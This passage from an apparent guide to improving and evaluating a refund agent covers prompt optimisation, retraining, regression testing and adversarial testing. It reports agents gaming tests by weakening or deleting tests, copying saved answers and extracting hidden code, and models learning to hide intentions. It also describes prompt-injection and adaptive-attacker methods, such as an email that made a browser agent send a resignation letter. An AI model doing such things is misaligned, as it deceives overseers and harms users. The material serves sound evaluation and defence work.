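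After editing the harness, the system trains the agent's model on good runs, then repeats the cycle. On three maths competitions and two models, a harness designed by people averaged 54.2%. One round of automatic edits without training reached 58.5%, and two full cycles reached 78.9%. Most of the improvement came after training began, although the harness also kept changing.

In a separate case study, the system worked on its own for more than 200 hours and produced 22 versions of a harness. It fixed a crash at startup, made the runs faster, and undid later prompts that conflicted with the way the model reasoned. The best version scored 63.3%. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the system repeatedly tested versions on the same competition, which has only 30 problems. Maths problems also have answers that a program can check, unlike many decisions a customer service agent makes.

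### GEPA: evolving a prompt

An operator that only wants to improve its prompts can use an automatic prompt optimiser. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that treats prompts as a population, in which better variants survive and produce new ones:

1. The operator supplies a starting prompt, example tasks and a function that scores each run and explains the score in words. GEPA divides the examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the selection set.
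2. For each selection example, GEPA notes which prompts have the best score so far. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every example, and picks one of the rest at random. Prompts that lead on more examples have a higher chance.
3. It runs the agent with this prompt on a few feedback examples and collects the traces, scores and explanations.
4. A language model reads this material, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the agent has several prompts, GEPA takes them in turn.
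5. GEPA runs the same few examples with the new prompt. If the score has not improved, it discards the prompt. Otherwise it scores the prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the population.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The second step keeps prompts that do best on some cases, even if their overall scores are lower. Suppose the online shop has one prompt that handles 80% of cases and another that handles only 60% but is the only one to get gift cards right. An optimiser that always continued from the best overall prompt would lose the second prompt's way of handling gift cards. GEPA keeps both prompts, and a later rewrite may handle gift cards as well as the cases the first prompt gets right. On four tasks, this way of choosing raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always choosing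 the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. On six tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, the average score rose from 45.2% to 54.9% with GEPA and to 48.9% with reinforcement learning. GEPA used about 3,900 scored runs per task, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. GEPA may have needed fewer runs because an explanation such as "the search repeated the original question" contains more information than a score of 0. Reinforcement learning did better on the competition maths problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

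Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across the six tasks from 53.0% to 62.0%, so operators that change models may keep some of the benefit. Prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the average to 65.2%. The tasks cover question answering, fact checking, maths, following instructions and protecting private data. None is a long conversation in which an agent changes a customer's records, so GEPA's effect on a refund agent is harder to predict.

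### ACE: adding to a playbook

GEPA replaces a whole prompt at every step. If an operator accumulates lessons this way over months, a single bad rewrite can delete most of them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

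Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Their own system, ACE, avoids it by storing lessons as separate entries in a list, which they call a playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often it has helped or misled the agent. ACE updates the list as follows:

1. The generator, which is the agent itself, attempts a task with the current list and marks the entries that were useful or misleading.
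2. The reflector, a second role for the same model, reads the run and its result and extracts lessons. It can revise them up to five times.
3. The curator, a third role, turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries.
4. An ordinary program adds the new entries, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates. It leaves the other entries as they are.

ACE can update the list before the agent is deployed, by going through a set of training tasks up to five times, or while the agent works.

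On AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent averaged 42.4% without a playbook, 46.4% with GEPA and 59.4% with ACE. To test the effect of separate entries, Zhang and colleagues also ran ACE without its incremental updates. On the easier of AppWorld's two test sets, the average fell from 70.3% to 56.9%, not far above the unaided agent's 53.3%. This drop is stronger evidence against repeated rewriting than the single collapse at step 61.

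ACE needs reliable feedback. On AppWorld it still reached 57.2% without the correct answers, because it could use the results of running the agent's code. Labelling terms in company reports, a financial task, gives no such signal. With correct answers, ACE raised accuracy on this task from 70.7% to 78.3%. Without them, it reached 71.1% when it learned in advance, but learning while doing the task lowered accuracy to 67.3%. The refund agent gets no reliable signal in normal use either, so the online shop would have to supply verdicts from its nightly check or from human reviewers before using a system like ACE.

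Occasional bad lessons did less harm than constant ones. When Zhang and colleagues told the reflector to produce a harmful lesson at every fifth step, accuracy on the labelling task fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. With a harmful lesson at every step, it fell to 66.7%.

ACE was also faster and cheaper to train than GEPA in Zhang and colleagues' tests on AppWorld, taking 2.6 hours instead of 15. In a separate analysis, it read 39 million tokens instead of 204 million, which would cost $39 instead of $204 at $1 per million. But in that analysis ACE went through the tasks once with one round of reflection, compared with up to five of each in the main results, and GEPA ran on its heaviest setting. The difference in the number of runs is even less certain. ACE used 75% fewer than GEPA in one comparison and 43% more in another, possibly because the two comparisons count different things.

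The longer prompt also costs more to run. With ACE, the agent read about 366,000 tokens per task, compared with 172,000 for the unaided agent. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, which cut ACE's input bill by 83% in one test. The shorter prompt would get a discount too, so the 83% saving doesn't show that the playbook adds almost nothing to the bill.

Agrawal and colleagues found that the better optimisers tended to produce shorter prompts, while Zhang and colleagues argue that short prompts leave out details the agent needs. Much of this disagreement probably comes from their choice of tasks. AppWorld has many tools with particular quirks, so listing those quirks in the prompt is useful. Zhang and colleagues concede that a few general instructions are often better for question answering, on which GEPA did well. A refund agent with twenty rules and three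 tools may not need a playbook of thousands of words.

### Retraining the model

Some errors persist however the operator words the prompt. Retraining can also make sense when an operator uses a small, cheap model for one narrow job, such as sorting the shop's incoming messages into returns, exchanges and complaints. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, built an agent that retrains such models from production logs. It diagnoses the failures in four stages:

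1. **Reading the traces.** The agent separates failed cases from successful ones, using verdicts and corrected answers from a judge model or a person.
2. **Sorting the failures.** It groups them by type and decides whether training could fix each group. A badly designed prompt, a wrong data format or a message that even people find ambiguous needs a different remedy.
3. **Confirming the weakness.** It writes new inputs that should trigger the suspected fault and tries them on the live model. If the model seems to confuse returns with exchanges, for example, the agent writes messages on the border between the two.
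4. **Checking earlier training.** It finds out what data the current model has already learned from, so that the new data fills gaps instead of repeating old lessons.

The agent then assembles a training set, roughly half of which is corrected failures. About 30% are hard negatives, which look similar to the corrected failures but need a different answer. For example, if a corrected failure is the exchange request "I'd like to send this back for a larger size", its hard negative might be the return request "I'd like to send this back, it's too small". Another 10% to 20% come from the old training data, because models often lose earlier skills when they learn new ones. Training always starts from the original base model, so the operator can undo a bad update by going back to the previous dataset.

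By default, the agent accepts a new model only if it scores at least 96% on the recorded failures and gets at most two cases wrong in a sample that the old model got right. A model could meet the first condition partly by memorising the corrected failures, because they also serve as training examples.

Atreja and colleagues report that their agent maintained or improved performance in all seven scenarios of a test with increasingly noisy logs, while retraining on all the data lowered performance by up to 43 points. In another test, accuracy at recognising what a user wanted rose from 84.9% to 99.3%. The researchers work for Fastino Labs, whose own models appear in some of the tests, and they built the logs from public benchmarks. The results support selecting training data carefully, but they come from single answers by small models. A model that runs a whole refund conversation would be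 harder to retrain, since the correct next action depends on everything that came before.

### Hazards of learning from logs

All these methods can make a prompt longer with every repair. If the online shop added a 40-token rule for each of its 50 daily wrongful refunds, the prompt would grow by 60,000 tokens in a month. Reading those tokens once in each of 10,000 daily conversations would use 600 million tokens a day, which would cost $600 at $1 per million before any discount. The extra text can also make the agent worse. Chen and colleagues found that too many accepted edits could overwhelm a weaker model. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it search for harmless-looking additions that lower a model's score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended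 its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. Ordinary patches are unlikely to do this much damage, since GEPA was searching for the worst case, but an operator can't assume that an irrelevant sentence has no effect.

One remedy is to use counters like ACE's to find and delete entries that never help. Another is to enforce a rule in a tool instead of the prompt. If the refund tool rejects claims made after the 30-day limit, the prompt no longer needs five warnings about it, only enough information for the agent to explain the refusal.

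A repair may also fit only the case that prompted it. After the kettle refund, a language model might propose the rule "if an order contains a kettle and a toaster, use the kettle's delivery date", which would fix the recorded conversation and hardly any others. GEPA's rewritten prompts also contain details from single examples, such as a suggested search for the population of the Madeira archipelago. That detail is harmless as an illustration of a general rule, but would be useless as the rule itself. "Count from the delivery of the item being returned" is a better rule for the shop, though it may still be wrong for a coffee machine whose missing part arrived two weeks later. Before adopting the rule, the shop can test it on newly written cases, including some in which the old behaviour was right. Pioneer Agent also writes new cases, to confirm a weakness.

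Logs contain text from customers and attackers, so a system that turns logs into instructions may copy a command planted in one conversation into the prompt used for every conversation. Training a model on its monitored reasoning can also teach it to hide its intentions.

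## Checking that a fix works and breaks nothing else

The shop has prepared version 2.5 of its refund agent, whose policy counts the 30 days from the delivery of the item being returned. Rerunning the kettle conversation shows whether the new policy changes that one outcome. The shop also needs to know whether the agent now handles other split orders correctly and still grants the refunds it should.

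### Turning a logged failure into a test

A trace becomes a test once the shop can rerun it from the same starting point and a program can check whether the result is right. For the kettle, the starting point is the customer's request, a stand-in refund tool, the date (14 May) and the order database as it stood at 10:02 that day. If the test used the current date instead, it would stop catching the error on 23 May. The toaster's delivery would then also be more than 30 days past, so an agent that still counted from it would decline the refund and pass.

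To pass, the agent must leave no refund for the kettle in the database and tell the customer that her claim is too late. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises operators to grade the result rather than the exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. Checking a particular step still makes sense when the policy requires it, such as getting the customer's confirmation, which τ-bench doesn't score.

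A test with the wrong required outcome can do more damage than a missing test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimisation, mostly for contract review. A data-loading bug had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the test counted this as an error, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

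Language models that write tests can cause a similar problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in past code changes, had models write tests for the faulty code, and accepted the tests unread. For between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, the tests would fail if someone corrected the code. In the shop's case, a model that copied the required outcome from the kettle trace would write a test that requires the £40 refund. The system that repairs the agent also shouldn't be able to edit the tests. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent that repaired tests sometimes got a passing result by weakening or deleting them.

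More people will read the test suite than the logs, so the shop should remove any personal data still in the trace. This edit can accidentally remove whatever triggers the fault, so the shop should confirm that version 2.4 still fails the finished test. It should also write one correct response and check that the test accepts it. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model never passes in many attempts is usually broken.

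*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that replays part of a recorded run and executes the rest with new code. The shop could test a new refund tool that rejects late claims by sending it the recorded £40 request, without calling the model. This costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. But testing a new policy text requires running the model, so the results vary from run to run.

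Chawla and Koul built such tests from six small incidents with simulated models. In one incident, the agent had used an order number as the refund amount. They then planted 192 small errors in the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51. No test built from those recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because each recording contains only one input. For example, a refund tool that allowed 35 days instead of 30 would still reject the 41-day-old kettle. The tests also missed the remaining 31 errors, which changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action.

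The shop therefore adds variants, each of which would expose a different bad repair:

| Order and request | Correct result | Bad repair it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle 41 days old, toaster 22; customer returns the kettle | Decline | One that changes nothing |
| Lamp 41 days old, rug 22; customer returns the lamp | Decline | A special rule for kettles |
| Kettle 41 days old, toaster 22; customer returns the toaster | Refund | Refusing all split orders |
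| Kettle 30 days old, toaster 5; customer returns the kettle | Refund | A limit one day too strict |
| Kettle 31 days old, toaster 5; customer returns the kettle | Decline | A limit one day too generous |

If the person or model writing the fix has seen the variants, passing them doesn't show that the fix generalises. The shop can show the writer the recorded case and hold back the other four.

### Cases the agent already gets right

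If every test in a suite is a refund request the agent should refuse, an agent could pass by refusing everyone. When Anthropic tested whether Claude searches the web at the right times, it included both questions that need a search and questions that don't, because testing only the first kind would favour a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Tasks that the agent learns to pass reliably can later move into a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100%.

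Edits by language models often break things that worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models long chains of programming requests. For every model, the most common cause of the first failure in a chain was new code that broke something outside the request. This accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures, but the percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the causes.

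Version 2.5 must break fewer than about 0.5% of the conversations the agent already handled correctly, or it will do more harm than good, as DAAF's repairs would at the shop. If it correctly handles 100 of these conversations, chosen at random, it could still be breaking 3%, or 300 a day. To rule out a rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence, the shop needs to rerun about 600 and find no regressions.

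A large suite can still lack the kind of task that an edit harms. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. While investigating users' complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the agent's prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it and promised to run a broad suite for every change to this prompt.

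Huo and colleagues point out that no accepted standard exists for when an agent's test suite is adequate. As a rough substitute, the shop can list the kinds of request in its recent traces, such as exchanges and gift cards, and check that the suite includes each one.

### Allowing for randomness

Suppose version 2.4 wrongly refunds the kettle in one run out of three. If the repair did nothing, version 2.5 would still pass eight runs in a row 4% of the time, so eight passes are fairly good evidence that the repair worked. For a fault that appears once in 100 runs, the shop would need about 300 passes to be about as sure.

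τ-bench's pass^k measures consistency across runs. If each run of a case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8, the chance that all eight of eight runs succeed, of 0.9^8, or 43%. If eight customers bring the same problem, there is a 57% chance that the agent mishandles at least one of them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is almost 100% for this agent when k is 8. That measure suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that works, but a refund agent gets one attempt per customer.

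A suite with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if every case succeeds nine times in ten. The agent is then slightly unreliable everywhere, and another rule in the policy probably won't help. If a tenth of the cases always fail and the rest always succeed, pass^8 is 90%, and the shop can look for a specific fault in the failing cases.

Before crediting an edit with a better score, the shop should also run the old version several times to see how much its score varies between runs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures this variation for agents that call tools.

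### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose both versions handle the same 200 cases once:

| | 2.5 right | 2.5 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 right | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| 2.4 wrong | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Version 2.5 fixes 18 cases and breaks 6, so the score rises by 6 points, from 75% to 81%. The 176 cases with unchanged results don't indicate which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 24 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is

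p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2^24 = 0.023.

Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. If the shop ignored the pairing and treated 150 out of 200 and 162 out of 200 as results from separate sets of cases, p would be about 0.15, and the shop might discard a useful repair. However, the McNemar test assumes the cases are independent, so if 10 of the 18 fixes are variants of the kettle case, they amount to closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

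Some of the 6 broken cases may be due to chance. If an unchanged agent has a 90% chance of success on every case and runs a suite of 200 twice, about 18 cases will appear newly broken and another 18 newly fixed. The shop should therefore run the 6 cases perhaps 20 times on each version. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies paired tests to repeated runs to find which tasks have become more or less reliable.

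If the 6 failures are real, the shop has to consider how serious they are, because the p-value counts every case equally. Suppose the 18 fixes each save £40, but in the 6 broken cases the agent reveals another customer's address. The shop should then reject version 2.5 despite its better score. If the shop decides before the comparison which failures rule out a release, it is harder to excuse them afterwards.

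Even mild failures can rule out a release. If the 150 cases that version 2.4 got right were a random sample of correct conversations, breaking 6 of them would mean a regression rate of 4%, eight times the 0.5% limit.

### How a test suite wears out

Each time the shop keeps an edit because it raised the score, it fits the agent more closely to those cases. Part of the apparent gain is luck. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and their results on 200 cases vary independently, the best will score about 85% on average. *RRSI* (2026) gives two other reasons the gain can be overstated: edits can encode patterns found only in the benchmark, and they can add complexity that raises the score without making the agent work better.

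Several studies have found this in agents. *EMHO* (2026) edits the harnesses of agents that navigate and handle objects. In several runs, later edits maintained or raised the score on the tasks used for editing, while the score on other tasks stalled or fell. The edited harnesses still beat the original on new tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that the prompt optimiser GEPA improved results on a first set of tasks, but its changes helped only slightly or made results worse on a second set.

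*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that edited a harness for command-line tasks, using 45 tasks to make the edits and 10 to choose the best version. On 34 new tasks, the average success rate across three models was 63.2% both before and after the edits. One task is worth almost three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small gain. In a separate test without new tasks, most of the apparent improvement came from trying several times. Five successive versions together solved 79.0% of tasks, while five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%.

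The main remedy is to hold some cases out before editing begins. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) generates its held-out tasks first and then rejects any training task that duplicates one. The shop should likewise keep near-identical customer conversations on the same side of the split. Wahi shows the models that edit the prompt only the training cases, and uses only the pass rate from the held-out cases. His system warns if the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't. On his largest suite, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5, which Wahi considers good evidence that the edits generalised. But there were only 19 held-out cases, so the held-out gain was two cases.

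Held-out cases also become less reliable tests if the shop runs them after every edit and keeps the version that scores best. It should use them once per release, to accept or reject a version it has already chosen. It can also draw fresh cases from production after the last edit. These can't have influenced the edit, and they include new products and new kinds of request, but someone has to decide the correct outcome for each. The old cases can stay in the regression suite because they can still show that a later edit has broken something. Simulated attackers also become less reliable tests when the shop uses them repeatedly to choose between versions.

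### Reading the runs that pass

A run can pass a test for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent should refuse to refund a kettle, and the test checks only that the database contains no refund. If the order lookup times out and the agent asks the customer to come back tomorrow, the run will pass even though the agent never refused the refund.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. By cheating, it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

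| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. An evaluator who trusted the automatic scores would have reported the highest one. The lowest may be too high if METR missed some cheating, or too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

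Wahi saw the same problem in contract review. Agents that could read files found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47. In a clean sandbox without tools, the score was 68.1%. One badly written case exposed the copying. To pass it, the agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer would do. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each suite, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

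The shop doesn't need to read every passing run. If 5% of passes are invalid, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one invalid pass. The shop should also read failed runs, because tests can reject correct work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults in the tests, including one that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

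### Letting agents revise themselves in use

Checking fixes takes time, whereas an agent that revised its own prompt, memory or tools while working could respond to a failure immediately. Huo and colleagues argue that an agent that learns from its failures gradually makes fewer errors, and they consider this necessary for sustainable automation.

The best evidence for letting agents revise themselves during use comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. With Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that could rewrite its memory, skills and tools during a game averaged 77.5, compared with 43.3 for one with a fixed harness and the same move limit. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agents wrote exploration tools, such as one for comparing successive images of the game. An operator could hardly have tested these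 revisions in advance, because they depended on rules the agent learned only by playing.

Revision works less well when the feedback is poor. On the command-line tasks, Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tried revising the harness without test results, so the models had to judge their own attempts. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, while the other two models each gained less than two points. AWS recommends validating every change offline for this reason. In Wahi's roughly fifty rounds of edits, the pass rate fell six times, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, and his system undid those edits. If the agents had been revising themselves in live use, users would have received the worse versions. Huo and colleagues, who support learning agents, also ask who would audit a change that an agent makes to itself.

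The disagreement arises largely because the situations differ. In a game, the agent gets frequent, reliable feedback, a mistake loses a few moves, and a bad revision affects only that game. The refund agent gets no such feedback, and a permanent revision would affect every later conversation. Waiting also costs the shop little. If split orders cause five wrongful £40 refunds a day, delaying the fix for a week of testing costs £1,400, whereas a revision that broke 3% of conversations would cause about 300 errors on its first day.

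The shop could still let the agent adapt within a conversation and suggest permanent changes, which would go through the same checks as any other edit. Offline checks can miss faults, as they did with Claude Code's word limits, so even after a version passes, the shop should release it to a small share of customers first.

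## Building simulated users and adversaries

The shop's regression suite covers requests customers have already made. To test version 2.5 on new conversations, the shop can have a language model play the customer while the agent works with stand-in tools. The same model can play an honest customer or one who wants a refund the policy forbids.

### Specifying a simulated customer

As in τ-bench, each simulated customer gets a hidden instruction. For a customer with a late kettle, it might contain these parts:

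| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get £40 back for the kettle in order 4471 |
| Persona | In a hurry, writes short messages, dislikes repeated questions |
| Facts to reveal | Mentions the kettle at once, gives the order number only if asked, doesn't remember the delivery date |
| Stopping rule | Leaves once the agent confirms a refund or has declined twice, or after 12 messages |

If the simulated customer gave every fact in her first message, the test couldn't show whether the agent asks for a missing order number. The rule for when she stops also affects the result, because a customer who leaves after the first refusal makes the agent look firmer than it is.

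A simulated user's persona can introduce differences the tester didn't intend. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people after removing cues about identity and behaviour from the instructions so that neither group would act out a character. An operator that wants variety can instead run the same goal with several personas and compare the results.

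### Adding a forbidden outcome

An adversary also needs a forbidden outcome to aim for and a check for whether it succeeded. For the kettle, the forbidden outcome is a refund after 30 days, and a program can check whether the order database contains one. The shop has to decide what the adversary controls, which might be only the customer's messages or also a document that the agent reads.

In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) derived forbidden outcomes from general principles, such as protecting the user's interests. They turned these into 15 specific rules for agents that order food, book local services and arrange travel. One rule forbids ordering food with an allergen when the agent knows the customer is allergic to it. They created 750 tasks by combining the rules with five places where an adversary could intervene. Overall, the adversary succeeded between 25% and 60% of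 the time, depending on the agent.

The rate depended heavily on what the adversary controlled. These are averages over seven agents on the food delivery tasks, before and after Zheng and colleagues put the relevant rules in the agent's prompt:

| What the adversary controls | Success rate | With the rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages | 20.3% | 4.6% |
| Outside content, such as product descriptions | 11.1% | 4.4% |
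| Results from the agent's internal tools | 74.3% | 45.3% |
| The agent's own instructions | 69.1% | 43.4% |

The shop's customers can write messages but can't edit the agent's instructions. An average over all the rows would greatly overstate the risk customers pose, so the shop should measure each kind of access separately.

The success check can change the result too. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios. Each has a role and task for the agent, an input that the attacker controls, and a program that checks whether the attack succeeded. In one scenario, the agent drafts replies to support tickets, and the attacker wins if a certain referral code appears in any draft. A reply to the attacker's own ticket counts, so a success doesn't mean that another customer would have seen the code.

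In 945 contests, the standard checks counted 108 successes for the attacker. Excluding cases where the agent approved faulty code but seemed to have repaired it first would lower the count to 97. Searching everything the agent wrote would raise it to 152, partly because that search includes cases where the agent only repeated the attacker's text. The success rate for the same transcripts therefore ranges from 10% to 16%, depending on the counting method.

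Zheng and colleagues used a judge model, and two people verified each verdict. The judge counts an attempted violation even if a tool blocks it. In one run, the agent tried to look up another customer's orders and the tool refused. A check for leaked data alone would have marked this run safe. The shop may want to count leaks as well as attempts, to measure the whole system and not only the agent.

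### Adversaries from weak to strong

| Adversary | How it chooses the next attempt | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Sends the same recorded inputs to every version | Contains only tricks that someone has already found |
| Scripted character | Follows a prepared story in its own words | Keeps to the story after the agent has seen through it |
| Adaptive model | Reads the agent's replies and changes its approach | Depends on the model's skill and willingness to attack |
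| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Adapts, and has learned from earlier successes | Costly to train, and may specialise in its training scenarios |
| Human red team | People use their own judgement and can change the goal | Slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly |

This order is only a rough guide, and a trained attacker can beat people at a well-defined task.

Fixed lists of attacks take little effort to run and make good regression tests, but they are a poor test of a different model. Jain and colleagues took the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed them three times against each of three models. The inputs succeeded again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally worked on, and in 12% against the other two. If the shop changed models and reran its old attacks, it would probably see far fewer succeed even if the new model were no safer. It should also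 run each recorded attack several times on any version it tests, since a third of the replays against the original model failed even though nothing had been fixed.

Most of the attacks in Risky-Bench are scripted. Zheng and colleagues prepared the attack for each task in advance and delivered it through the simulated customer or a tool result.

In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker adapts. Three models each played both attacker and defender in all 21 scenarios, five times per pairing. The attacker had up to 15 rounds. The defender started a new conversation each time, while the attacker could see its earlier attempts, the replies, and feedback from the success check. The table shows how often it had succeeded by a given round:

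| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

An operator that scored only the first attempt would conclude that these agents were almost perfectly secure. The rates were still rising at round 15, so the last row doesn't show their maximum. Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

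Extra attempts help even an attacker that learns nothing. Only 0.3% of first attempts succeeded. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 4.7% of the time, but the actual figure was 11.4%. A separate control on three scenarios provides better evidence that learning mattered. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36 with the same number of attempts.

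Attacks also succeeded less often when the defender remembered earlier attempts. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, they succeeded in 31% of contests, compared with 57% when every attempt opened a new conversation. A refund agent that can't see previous chats has the same weakness, because a customer it has just refused can open a new chat and try again. The shop could give the agent a record of refused claims for each order and test whether that helps.

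Success rates varied about threefold between attackers. Across all defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Models sometimes refuse to attack, so a low rate may reflect refusals. Together, the three found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, though they had three times as many contests.

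Average rates can also hide opposite weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed another user's secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When the attacker invented an authority for its claims, Gemini gave in 26 times out of 60 and Opus never did. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph to the prompt telling the agent to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the two scenarios with invented authority, they fell from 23 to zero. The secret leaked exactly as often as before, but an operator who saw only the total would not know that this weakness remained.

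As in the regression suite, the shop needs honest customers alongside the adversaries, to catch an agent that refuses everyone. Jain and colleagues tested agents on both attacks and ordinary requests in a competition where teams built different harnesses around one small model. Attack success ranged from 5.7% to 32.2% across the defending harnesses. The median team gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary requests at the first attempt, and teams with safer harnesses did not do noticeably worse on those requests. The attack and helpfulness results may come from different versions of a team's harness, so this is only modest evidence that security needn't make an agent less useful.

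### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for its user. Anyone who can email the user or publish a web page can try a prompt injection on it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for such attacks itself:

1. A language model acting as the attacker proposes an injection.
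2. A simulator works out how the Atlas agent would react and returns a full trace of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker studies the trace, revises the injection and tries again, often several times, before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on its successes and failures.
5. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that the current version fails to resist. It also uses the traces to improve monitoring, safety instructions and other safeguards outside the model.

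In one simulated case, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it used strategies not seen in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. In response, OpenAI retrained the agent and had released it to all Atlas users in a security update by 22 December 2025. OpenAI can also feed techniques from real attacks into the same loop.

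A trace is much more useful to an attacker than a pass-or-fail result because it shows where the agent's reasoning flagged a possible attack. OpenAI has a head start because outsiders never see the agent's full reasoning. For the same reason, the trained attacker's success rate would not directly estimate what outsiders could achieve.

The December post is good evidence that the loop finds new attacks, but it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became, because it gives no success rates from before or after the update. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

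Figures became available in July 2026 for a later attacker, GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained together with a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still finishing their tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find harder attacks. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios that were not in GPT-Red's training and for which human red-teamers had also proposed attacks. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and the humans on 13%.

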